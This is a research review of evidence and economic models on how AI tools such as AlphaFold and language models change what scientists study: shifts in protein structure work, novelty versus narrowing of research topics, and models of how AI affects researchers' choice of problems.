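Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold drew experimenters towards familiar proteins. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated the share of amino acids that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They then tested whether experimental work on proteins with a higher share grew faster after the release, allowing for differences in how much biologists already knew about each protein.

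For a protein that AlphaFold predicted confidently along its whole length, new entries in the archive rose by 41%, and further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise, and the proteins solved for the first time tended to be closer to ones with known structures. Experimenters produced more structures of proteins in unusual shapes or attached to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 couldn't supply, but fewer with new folds or from families that nobody had solved before.

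Mohnen and Gans see a risk for future AI, because the results of current experiments become training data for later models. A protein structure from an unexplored family could improve later predictors for everyone, but the laboratory that pays to determine it gets little of that benefit.

The 41% increase and Hill and Stein's finding that total output barely changed can both be true, because Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones. If experimenters solved 100 structures of each kind before the release, then 117 well-predicted and 83 poorly predicted ones afterwards, well-predicted proteins would have gained 41% relative to the others with no change in the total.

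Another difference is harder to explain. Hill and Stein found that the average confidence score of the proteins experimenters chose fell slightly, by about one point. It should have risen if work had shifted strongly towards well-predicted proteins. Jerry Qian's *AI in the Lab* (2026) also conflicts with Mohnen and Gans's findings. According to Hill and Stein, Qian found that within narrow classes of protein, structural biologists moved away from proteins with confidence scores above 90, especially when few other scientists needed the structures.

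Both responses make sense because a good prediction makes it less worthwhile to measure a protein's shape but easier to study how the protein moves or binds to a drug. Mohnen and Gans include both effects in their model. Which effect is larger in the data may depend on whether economists compare proteins within a narrow class or across all of them, and on how they adjust for earlier research.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) disagrees with Mohnen and Gans more directly, reporting a strong association between AlphaFold 2 and novel protein structures. Its *Impacts of AI in Science* describes this as a commissioned study of 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. The association could arise even if AlphaFold didn't change what anyone studied, because teams working on unusual proteins most need a predicted starting structure. Mohnen and Gans largely avoid this problem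 by comparing proteins, so their result is the better evidence about experimental structures.

AlphaFold could have narrowed the set of protein structures that people measured while broadening research on what proteins do. Hill and Stein found that other biologists spread out. A biologist who can look up a predicted shape no longer has to wait for an experimenter to measure it before studying a neglected protein.

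There is less evidence that AlphaFold brought fields together. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied academic laboratories that lost to the first AlphaFold in the 2018 CASP competition. Cavalli expected laboratory heads with broad expertise to cut staff, and specialists to expand and hire computer scientists. Hill and Stein report that laboratories run by life-science specialists did hire more computer scientists, whereas Agrawal and colleagues describe the result as an increase in biologists. Hiring computer scientists would put more varied knowledge within one team. But these laboratories were AlphaFold's competitors, and they were responding to a program that DeepMind had not yet released for free.

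Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Zhengyi Yu, who found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2, and that this widened the citation gap between them and their less-cited colleagues.

### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, which made it more useful for drug discovery and more valuable commercially. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug company under the same owner, and they published it in May 2024 without releasing the code or the model's parameters. Outsiders could use it only through a website that limited how many structures they could predict each day.

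A researcher interviewed in Rockefeller University's *AI could accelerate drug discovery but only if we can trust it* called AlphaFold 3 a black box. With AlphaFold 2, his group had been able to examine the model and predict as many protein structures as it liked. More than 500 people signed an open letter arguing that published research must be reproducible. DeepMind and Isomorphic then promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use, and did so in November 2024, six months after publication.

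By then other groups were building their own versions. The start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model, Chai-1, in September 2024. In November researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which companies could use freely too. Similarly, before DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, a group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, a somewhat less accurate program, using ideas that DeepMind had described in outline.

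Access to the code also led to further research. Technion's *A Major Leap Forward in Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) describes a method that makes AlphaFold 3 predict a range of shapes for a protein instead of one, which addresses the weakness Chakravarty and colleagues had identified. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026. By then, researchers had used the public predictions in work towards a malaria vaccine and more resilient crops, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

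AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to copy. DeepMind had described the method in detail in a journal, and most of the experimental structures needed to train a copy were in a public archive.

In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, but gave its competitors much less to work with. Scientific American reports that the company is keeping the system proprietary, and that its 27-page technical report gives little insight into how to achieve similar results. Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a scientific AI tool stays closed, but only if its method and training data are public.

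### Why other AI systems may have different effects

Few fields have a public archive like the Protein Data Bank. Journals have required researchers to deposit their structures there since the 1990s. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures represent about $13 billion of experiments. AlphaFold's success depended on these decades of open science, and a free predictor would be less useful in a field where companies had kept most of the data private.

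AlphaFold's predictions are also easy to check. CASP tests programs on structures they haven't seen, confidence scores show users which predictions are weak, and an experiment can usually settle a doubtful case. When a general language model proposes an explanation for a disease, there may be no reliable way to tell from its output how likely the explanation is to be right. A language model can also suggest what to study, whereas AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure and scientists decide what to do next.

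These studies measure the effect of making AlphaFold's predictions available, not the effect of making them free. Everyone got the predictions at the same time, so there was no similar group of scientists who had to pay or go without. The evidence on the effect of free access still comes mainly from studies of access to mice, genes and satellite images. The six months in which outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website might provide a more direct comparison, although rival models would shorten the period in which anyone lacked access.

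## Whether AI widens or narrows the range of ideas, 2023–2026

Across science as a whole, papers that use AI are more likely than others to cite journals that seldom appear together, which suggests unusual combinations of ideas. Yet as a group they cover a slightly narrower range of topics. Both findings can be true because papers can each combine ideas in unusual ways (recombinant novelty) and still resemble one another in topic (low collective diversity). Neither finding shows that AI has narrowed science as a whole, and a large study from November 2026 found little change in most fields.

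### How to score a combination

Nobody can watch ideas being combined, so researchers look for traces of it in reference lists. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers and treated every pair of journals in a paper's references as a combination. Some pairs are common only because both journals are large. To allow for this, they shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, and compared the real counts with the shuffled ones:

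score = (real count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose scientists cite two journals together 40 times in a year, and the pair appears 100 times on average in the shuffled data, with a standard deviation of 15. Its score is (40 − 100)/15, or −4, so the combination is rarer than expected by chance. If the pair had appeared 400 times, it would score +20. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored about +22 when paired with *Experientia* and −18 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

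A paper has many pairs of cited journals, so Uzzi and colleagues gave each paper two scores. The median shows how conventional its typical pair is, and the 10th percentile shows whether it contains unusual pairs. For example, a paper with five references has ten pairs. If four references are to chemistry journals that papers often cite together and one is to a heart journal, the six chemistry pairs might each score 120 and the four pairs that include the heart journal −5. The median is 120 and the 10th percentile is −5, so this is a conventional paper with an unusual element.

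Papers like this did best. The table shows how often papers became "hits", meaning they were among the 5% most cited over eight years.

| Typical pair | Unusual pairs | Share that became hits |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Rarer than chance | 9.1% |
| Highly conventional | None rarer than chance | 5.8% |
| Less conventional | Rarer than chance | 5.3% |
| Less conventional | None rarer than chance | 2.1% |

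("None" here means that the low score was above zero, so a few of a paper's pairs might still be rare.)

About 7% of papers were in the most successful group. Teams of three or more included unusual pairs in about 50% of their papers, compared with 36% for solo authors, which fits the idea that teams help with the burden of knowledge. But citations measure attention, and familiar material may help a new idea win acceptance. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, even though his new calculus had helped him find them.

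Unusual combinations are also risky. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) found that patented inventions using new components or new combinations were less useful on average but varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Suppose ten familiar inventions are worth 10 each, while nine unusual ones are worth 1 each and a tenth is worth 60. The unusual ones average 6.9, so a cautious company would avoid them. But if people adopt only the best invention, as in Jones's model, the unusual group is worth six times as much as the familiar one.

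A tool that pushes researchers towards unusual combinations could lower the average quality of their papers and still speed up progress. If it mainly helped them produce more of what usually works, it would raise average quality but slow progress.

### More unusual combinations in individual papers

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), Ding, Lawson and Shapira report the largest estimate of AI's effect on recombinant novelty. They compared about 700,000 papers that used AI with 430,000 that didn't, all published between 2004 and 2024. Like Uzzi and colleagues, they scored each paper by how rarely scientists cite the journals in its reference list together. After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, they found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for novelty.

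They also checked whether a paper's title or abstract introduced a new phrase that at least one later paper reused. Introducing such a phrase is closer to inventing a concept than to combining existing ones. After adjustments, AI papers were only 5 points more likely to do this. In the raw data, they were slightly less likely, at 20.6% compared with 22.4%.

The results differ according to what researchers did with AI.

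| Type of AI paper | Advantage in recombinant novelty (points) | Advantage in new phrases (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies an existing AI model to a research problem | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| Adapts a model to suit the problem | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Develops AI methods | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| All AI papers | 16.1 | 5.0 |

Part of the effect on recombinant novelty comes from the way it is measured. A biologist who uses a standard image-recognition program to count cells has to cite both computer science and biology, so the paper scores as unusual even if the biology is routine. Ding and colleagues concede that the advantage of papers applying existing models may be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical". Those papers have the highest scores for combination and the lowest for new phrases, as one would expect if many of them used a tool from another field to answer a familiar question.

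These combinations can still be useful. Doctors got a useful screening method by borrowing algorithms from astronomers, without needing a new concept. But the first laboratory to borrow a method has done something different from the thousandth, and a score based on journals may not distinguish between them for years.

Measures based on text avoid some of this problem. Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied about 3 million papers in 80 fields from 2000 to 2022. They looked for new words, phrases, and pairs of words or phrases, and for papers whose meaning was far from anything published in the previous five years. They found that AI increased novelty and citations overall, but some fields gained little or nothing and a few did worse.

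The benefit was greatest in fields where knowledge is fragmented, such as the search for drug targets, while AI's potential remained largely unused in industrial engineering. This fits the theory that AI helps most where people struggle to find connections. However, the first paper to mention a neural network alongside a particular species of fish would also contain a new pair of phrases, so measuring new combinations from text doesn't entirely remove the mechanical effect.

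### A narrower range of topics

The best-known evidence of narrowing is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics to focus on people who use AI rather than develop it.

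The researchers trained the language model BERT to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They checked it against a sample of 1,320 papers that experts had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It mistook a geoscience paper containing the words "representing" and "deep" for an AI paper. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total, most of which used older kinds of machine learning. A paper wouldn't count if a scientist had only asked ChatGPT to improve its abstract.

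Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that turns each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, placing papers on similar subjects close together. In each field they:

1. drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random;
2. found the centre of each group;
3. measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper;
4. repeated this 1,000 times.

The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers were narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

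The study measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. It didn't count topics, though the result is often described as AI shrinking the range of scientific topics by about 5%. The measure also depends on one extreme paper in each sample. If 999 papers lie within 5 units of the centre and one lies 10 units away, the range is 10, and it falls to 5 or less if that paper drops out of the sample. Repeating the draw reduces this problem, and a separate measure of how evenly papers are spread also showed more concentration among AI papers, so the difference between the two groups looks real, though small.

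It is less clear that AI narrowed the fields themselves. Suppose a field has 100 geologists, each studying a different topic. If ten newcomers arrive with AI and all choose one of those topics, the AI group is extremely narrow, but the field still covers 100 topics. If ten of the original geologists take up AI and all move to the topic of one other colleague, the field covers only 90. A comparison between AI papers and other papers would look the same in both cases.

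Hao and colleagues also found that papers building on the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than normal. They describe the researchers as "lonely crowds" who gather around popular results without engaging with one another. Researchers who don't read each other's work can't combine it, and they are more likely to duplicate it.

There is a less worrying explanation for at least part of this. A cardiologist and a geologist may both cite the same AI paper for its method and have no reason to cite each other. Consistent with this, the papers that cited a given AI paper covered a range 3.46% wider than those citing a given non-AI paper.

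### How every paper can become more novel while a field narrows

A small example helps reconcile the two sets of results. Each idea is a point on a line, and the distance between two points shows how different the ideas are. Each paper joins two ideas, and its topic is their midpoint. Four biologists work around points 0, 10, 20 and 30. At first, each writes a paper joining two ideas in their own area that are one unit apart. Then each combines their own subject with the same AI method, which lies at 15.

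| Biologist's subject | Distance joined before | Topic before | Distance joined after | Topic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 20.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 30.5 | 15 | 22.5 |

Each of the four papers now combines ideas that are at least five times as far apart as before. But the papers' topics span only 15 units, down from 30, because all four share one idea.

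The field in the table narrows because everybody chose the same idea to combine with their own. Combinations of distant ideas don't have to narrow a field. If the biologist at 0 had chosen an idea at −15, and the one at 30 had chosen an idea at 45, their topics would have been −7.5 and 37.5, and the field would have covered 45 units.

The novelty in the table is also temporary. Once thousands of biologists have used the method, journals in the two fields will routinely appear together, and the pair's score will rise until it counts as conventional. Researchers would then need another distant idea to keep their papers as novel as before. Meanwhile, the topics could stay bunched together.

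### Who adopts AI, and on which topics

Scientists who use AI may have differed from other scientists before they adopted it. Hao and colleagues report that AI users publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and receive 4.84 times as many citations. But the study identifies AI users by their AI papers, and people who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI. If 1% of all papers used AI at random, a scientist with two papers would have a 2% chance of counting as a user, while one with 50 papers would have a 39% chance. Productive scientists would therefore be overrepresented among AI users even if AI had no effect on their work.

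A matched comparison in the same study found much smaller gaps. Hao and colleagues compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar records up to then but never adopted it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. Most of the threefold gap is therefore probably due to differences between the scientists who adopt AI and those who don't. Even these smaller gaps could have other causes, such as a move to a better-funded laboratory in the year a scientist adopted AI.

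Selection could also explain the novelty results. A physicist who already works with biologists is more likely both to try a method from another field and to cite an unusual mix of journals. Ding and colleagues adjust for the number of authors and institutions on a paper, but that adjustment doesn't show whether the same people would have written something more conventional without AI.

AI research also concentrates on topics with plentiful data, because scientists need data to train models. Bazzichi and colleagues call this the "streetlight effect", after the person who looks for lost keys where the light is best. Hao and colleagues found that AI was more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and that this correlation rose from 0.24 in the early machine-learning period to 0.43 since 2023. A topic's earlier citations, originality and funding had almost no relationship with AI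 use.

How often papers mention data is only a rough measure of how much data a topic has, since a paper that trains a model will usually mention its data. More AI papers would therefore raise a topic's score even if the data were no more abundant. The streetlight effect also can't fully explain the narrowing, because when Hao and colleagues divided topics into ten groups by how often papers mentioned data, AI papers were still narrower within every group.

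If scarce data are part of the reason research narrows, AI may also help widen it, as when AlphaFold's predictions drew biologists to neglected proteins. A chemist who uses AI to analyse an existing archive has less reason to move beyond topics with plentiful data than one who uses it to make new measurements possible. Hao and colleagues argue for more AI that makes new measurements possible.

### What changed after ChatGPT

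Most of the AI papers in these studies came from specialists who trained or applied models. Language models reached nearly everyone else, and their effects may differ because they can search the literature of any field. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of language model use in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, identified the words it favoured, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts.

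Authors posted more preprints after their first abstract with signs of AI use, and the increase was largest for those who probably found writing in English hardest. Depending on the preprint server, the increase was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. If easier writing lets more of the first group publish, readers will encounter ideas that might otherwise have stayed local.

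Kusumegi and colleagues also found that after adopting a language model, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and slightly less well known. A change to the search engine Bing gives better evidence that AI contributed to this. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached the preprint server arXiv through Bing began opening books 26% more often, along with newer and less-cited papers, compared with visitors from Google.

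These results count against the fear that language models would send everyone to the same famous papers. They are weaker evidence about recombination, because a newer or less-cited paper may still come from the reader's own field. The comparison between authors also doesn't prove cause and effect, because an author posts more abstracts in a productive year and so has more chances to be identified as an AI user that year.

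More text also made good work harder to recognise. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. Reviewers could apparently once use complex writing as a rough sign of careful work, but no longer can. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on the reputation of authors and universities, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI had helped.

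By November 2026 there was enough data to look for changes across the whole literature. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Unlike Hao and colleagues, they included all papers, whether or not the authors had used AI.

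| Field | Topic diversity, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | Almost flat |
| Computer science | Steady decline that began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021 |
| Health and life sciences | Apparent sharp decline after 2022, mostly due to standard text |

Most of the decline in variety among biomedical papers disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases. The decline had at first looked like strong evidence that language models were making research more uniform, but journals had been adding standard statements about licences, data and each author's contribution. Measures based on wording can therefore show papers becoming more alike when their ideas have not. For example, if two papers of 1,000 words have nothing in common and a publisher adds the same 100 words to both, 9% of each paper is now identical, although neither author has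 changed topic.

Language models changed how scientists write. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 words and found that 796, including "underscore", became significantly more common after 2022, while plain words such as "good" became rarer. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. Researchers who relied on word choice alone could easily mistake this shared style for shared ideas.

An average over random pairs can also miss narrowing. If 5% of a field's researchers abandoned their own topics for the same new one, only one pair of papers in 400 would have both papers on that topic, so the average would barely move. The flat lines are good evidence against a large change in what scientists study, but weaker evidence against a small one. The lines also end in 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026 could have had much effect on published research.

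### When everyone asks the same model

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write short stories and randomly chose which of them got ideas from a language model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided. This is the same pattern as in the example of the four biologists, though the experiment tested fiction rather than science.

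In the same year, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 specialists in language processing to write research proposals or to judge them without knowing where they came from. The judges rated a language model's proposals as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. But when the researchers had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

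A follow-up in 2025 suggested that the judges had been too generous. Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned proposals written by people or by the model. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers' scores then fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including on novelty, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared. The human ideas scored higher on several measures, and the model's ideas may have looked original on paper partly because nobody had yet found their flaws.

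Switching to another company's model may not bring much variety. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to many language models and found that each model tended to repeat itself, and that different models often gave very similar answers. This isn't surprising, since developers train their models on much the same text and by similar methods.

All these experiments used models that are now far behind the best. Newer models have produced original mathematics, so the low scores from 2025 are a poor guide to the quality of their ideas. But better ideas aren't necessarily more varied, since a model could propose the same excellent projects to everybody.

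Suppose 100 researchers each choose a project at random from 1,000 possibilities, and each project has a 10% chance of working. They will try about 95 different projects and make about 9.5 discoveries. Now suppose they all consult a model that recommends one of 20 projects, each with a 20% chance. Every researcher's project is twice as likely to work, but the group tries only 20 projects and makes four discoveries. Each researcher has a good reason to follow the model even though the group would find more without it. (This assumes that several people trying the same project succeed or fail together.)

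How much this duplication lowers λ in the knowledge production function should depend on what researchers tell the model. The 4,000 ideas came from repeated requests on the same topic, but a scientist can give the model unpublished results or an odd observation that others don't have.

*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that language models make ideas more uniform within a field but easier to move between fields, because they translate specialist vocabulary into common terms. In one hypothetical example, an Alzheimer's research team notices that a compound suggested by AI shares a feature with one suggested for cancer, and connects the two. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first and then recover as people make such connections, but only if they rework the model's answers instead of accepting them as they are. He offers no new data, and the flat trends in most fields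 up to 2025 show neither the fall nor the recovery.

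## How AI changes which combinations researchers choose to try: models of 2025 and 2026

Economists have begun to model how AI affects researchers' choice of what to study. In Joshua Gans's model, modest AI can keep scientists close to what they already know, and only strong AI leads them to explore further away. In a model by Emanuele Bazzichi, Massimo Riccaboni and Fulvio Castellacci, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but competition can discourage companies from trying. The numbers in both models are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts.

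### Filling the gaps between known answers

Gans builds on *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), in which Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider place all questions on a line, where nearby questions tend to have similar answers. In one of their examples, scientists know only that the answer to question 0 is 42. Their best guess for every other question is also 42, but it becomes less reliable with distance. If they then learn that the answer to question −1.2 is 46.6, their best guess for the question halfway between the two becomes 44.3, and their uncertainty about it, measured by variance, falls by half.

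*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models an AI tool that perfectly answers any question lying between two questions with known answers, provided those two are no further apart than the tool's range. The tool can't help with questions beyond the last known answer. For example, if doctors know how a drug works at 10 mg and 50 mg, the tool might predict the effect of 30 mg but not of 100 mg.

Decision-makers such as doctors use the tool, and scientists earn rewards according to how much their discoveries improve those decisions. Without AI, a discovery at distance d beyond the last known point is worth:

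d − d²/(6q)

Here q is the largest variance at which a doctor would still act on a prediction. The first term is the new ground between the two points, and the second is what doctors lose because their predictions about that ground are uncertain. If q is 10 and research costs nothing, the best distance is 30, and a discovery at that distance is worth 15. With AI, any discovery within the tool's range is worth the full d, because the tool removes the uncertainty.

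| AI's range | Value of a discovery at the edge of that range | Value of a discovery at 30 | Distance scientists choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |

In this example, scientists ignore the AI if its range is below 15. Between 15 and 30, they "work to the AI", as Gans puts it, by taking shorter steps that the tool can fill in. They go further than before only when its range exceeds 30. Improving the range from 10 to 20 therefore makes research less adventurous, while improving it further to 40 makes research more adventurous.

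In the middle regime, scientists take shorter steps than usual to stay within the AI's range. Gans says that this regime exists only if research is cheap enough, but his assumptions imply that it always exists. If the AI's range barely covers the scientists' usual distance, they get perfect predictions for the same work. If the range fell slightly short of that distance, they would therefore accept a slightly shorter step to keep those predictions.

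Gans regards these shorter steps as an efficiency gain, a conclusion that assumes the AI never improves. With an AI of range 20, ten discoveries spaced 20 apart are worth 200, while ten spaced 30 apart are worth only 150. If the AI's range later rose to 30, the widely spaced discoveries would be worth 300 and the closely spaced ones still 200. When AI is improving quickly, scientists who match their work to the current tool may be choosing steps that are too short for the next one.

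The tool also makes it more rewarding to fill existing gaps. With a range of 25 mg, it can't cover the 40 mg gap between the two known doses. An experiment at 30 mg would split that gap into two 20 mg gaps, which the tool can cover. Gans suggests that funders could pay for occasional discoveries beyond the AI's range, up to twice as far from existing knowledge, and then for one more halfway between the new discovery and what was already known.

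These results concern AI that helps people use knowledge. In the paper's latest abstract, Gans also finds that AI that helps scientists do research encourages them to consolidate established areas, because it makes work there easier. AI that works as a researcher could have a different effect on people. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) finds that when "AI geniuses" arrive, human geniuses at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest.

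The weakest assumption is that AI can only fill in between known points. AI systems have since produced original mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with this assumption, although some proofs work by connecting known results. Gans's main example is AlphaFold, which he says led structural biologists to shift to the proteins it predicts poorly. Studies of AlphaFold disagree on whether this happened, and Gans's later work with Mohnen suggests the opposite.

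### Whether thinly spread knowledge slows growth

*Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans 2025) extends the argument to the whole economy. AI with a modest range encourages closely spaced discoveries, which raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find. AI with a wide range encourages scientists to explore, which spreads knowledge more thinly and slows growth, even though AI also raises productivity directly.

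The result depends on research being more productive where knowledge is dense. In an earlier abstract of the same paper, Gans reported the opposite effect on growth, with wide-ranging AI speeding it up in the long run and limited AI holding back new ideas. Stronger AI leads to more exploration in both versions, so the result about what scientists choose is much more secure than the result about growth.

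Gans also finds that a monopoly supplier of AI can improve welfare by restricting its use, which prevents excessive exploration, while competition between suppliers makes the distortion worse. This supports making AI expensive only if researchers would otherwise explore too much. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans calls broad access essential because scientists need to be able to use AI readily to extend knowledge in steps that suit it. The model in that paper has no penalty for spreading knowledge thinly.

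### Distant combinations and the rivals they attract

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Bazzichi and colleagues worry that companies will explore too little. In their model, each company chooses the distance d between the ideas it tries to combine. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they do. A successful company gets a monopoly on an improved product until the next innovator replaces it. New companies start doing research as long as they expect to cover their costs.

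AI raises the rate of discovery at every distance, with the largest proportional increase at long distances. It also makes research cheaper. But rivals have the same AI, so they also make discoveries faster, and more of them enter the field.

A successful combination of distant ideas also creates opportunities for other researchers. The paper's example is econophysics, which applies methods from physics to economics and gave both fields new ideas to combine. This is good for science but risky for the company that made the discovery, because its rivals can use the new opportunities to replace it.

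A company has chosen the best distance when the benefit of going slightly further exactly equals the cost:

h = s + (u/e) × H/(r + H)

- **h** is the percentage gain in knowledge, and therefore in profit, from a slightly more distant success.
- **s** is the percentage fall in the rate of discovery.
- **(u/e) × H/(r + H)** is the percentage fall in the value of the monopoly because the success attracts more competition.

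In the last term, u measures how quickly opportunities for others grow with distance. Crowding, e, is the extent to which additional companies reduce each other's rate of discovery. If e is low, there is room for many more rivals. H is the number of discoveries per year in the whole economy, and r is the interest rate. A monopoly is worth 1/(r + H) years of profit. With r at 5%, that is ten years if H is 0.05 and five if H is 0.15.

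### Following the numbers

In their simulation, Bazzichi and colleagues assume that a success at distance d multiplies knowledge by 1 + d^0.6. If AI does a share α of research tasks, the rate of discovery is proportional to e^(−d/(1 + 2α)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. Automating half the tasks therefore raises the rate by 65% at a distance of 1 and by 172% at a distance of 2. They also assume that opportunities for later researchers grow as e^(0.5d), that each company's rate of discovery falls with the square root of the number of companies, that AI costs a fifth as much as human labour for the same work, and that the interest rate is 5%.

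Solving their equations with these values gives the following results. The first and last rows are limiting cases.

| Share of tasks automated | Penalty from fewer discoveries (s) | Penalty from faster replacement | Total penalty | Distance chosen | Expected yearly growth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 0.099 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.184 | 0.9% |
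| 80% | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.193 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.191 | 1.7% |

The extra gain from going further, h, shrinks with distance, so companies choose more distant combinations when the total penalty is lower. Automation at first makes distant combinations much easier, and s falls by half. After that, s falls more slowly, while the threat of replacement keeps growing. The total penalty is lowest at about 80% automation, where Bazzichi and colleagues report the peak in distance.

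The fall after the peak is only about 1%, too small to matter in practice. Competition has a much larger effect on distance before and after the peak. If distant successes opened no extra opportunities for others, the chosen distance would rise from 0.14 with no automation to 0.86 with full automation, instead of from 0.099 to 0.191.

Without those extra opportunities, more automation always leads the company to combine more distant ideas. Faster rivals still shorten every monopoly, but by the same amount whatever distance the company chose, so they give it no reason to prefer nearby ideas. Automation can lead the company to choose closer ideas only if a more distant success attracts more competition than a nearby one, and if the effect of faster and more numerous rivals outweighs the help that AI gives to distant combinations.

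The reversal is large in a second simulation, where Bazzichi and colleagues make distant successes more valuable and let them open more opportunities. They also weaken crowding, so more rivals enter. Distance then rises from 0.098 to 0.152 when AI does a quarter of the tasks, but falls to 0.036 under full automation, where companies would combine much closer ideas than they did without AI.

The researchers chose all these values for illustration rather than estimating them from data. When they varied the values one at a time, distance rose and then fell in most cases, but not when crowding was severe or when distant successes opened no extra opportunities. The model therefore shows that a reversal is possible, but not how likely it is in any real industry.

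The March 2026 version of the paper had a more dramatic result, that distance would fall to zero under full automation. This followed almost directly from the assumed formula for AI's power, which included the share of tasks done by people, raised to a positive exponent, and so made AI useless when people did nothing. The October version removes this assumption, and the reversal now comes from competition alone.

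### Growth, cheaper AI and welfare

Research can become less ambitious while knowledge grows faster. In the model, expected growth is the number of discoveries per year multiplied by the logarithm of what each one adds to knowledge. In the baseline simulation, growth keeps rising after distance peaks because discoveries become more frequent. In the second simulation, Bazzichi and colleagues report that growth peaks at about 70% automation. Solving the equations suggests that growth then falls by only about 6%, even though distance shrinks rapidly.

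Cheaper AI has a similar effect. Suppose AI does half the tasks and its price falls from half the cost of human labour to a fifth. The chosen distance between combined ideas falls from 0.214 to 0.184, because more rivals can afford to do research, but growth rises from 0.7% to 0.9% a year. Bazzichi and colleagues find the same pattern when the relative price changes gradually. In this model, cheap and widely available AI speeds up progress by increasing the number of discoveries, although each combines closer ideas.

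Companies still choose a shorter distance than is best for society as long as a typical discovery raises knowledge by less than about 172%. In the baseline simulation, discoveries raise it by 25% to 37%. A company considers its own profit and the risk of being replaced, but ignores what everyone else gains from later discoveries. Bazzichi and colleagues show that welfare would rise if all companies aimed slightly further, holding automation and the number of companies fixed. They compare only long-run outcomes, so they don't count the costs of the transition.

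The best distance for society depends heavily on the model's formulas. With no automation, the baseline values put it at 0.88, almost nine times as far as companies choose. Above 50% automation there is no best distance, because welfare keeps rising however far companies reach. This happens because the opportunities that a success opens grow exponentially with distance, without limit, and above that level of automation they grow faster than the chance of success falls. The conclusion that companies should aim somewhat further is more believable than any estimate of how much further.

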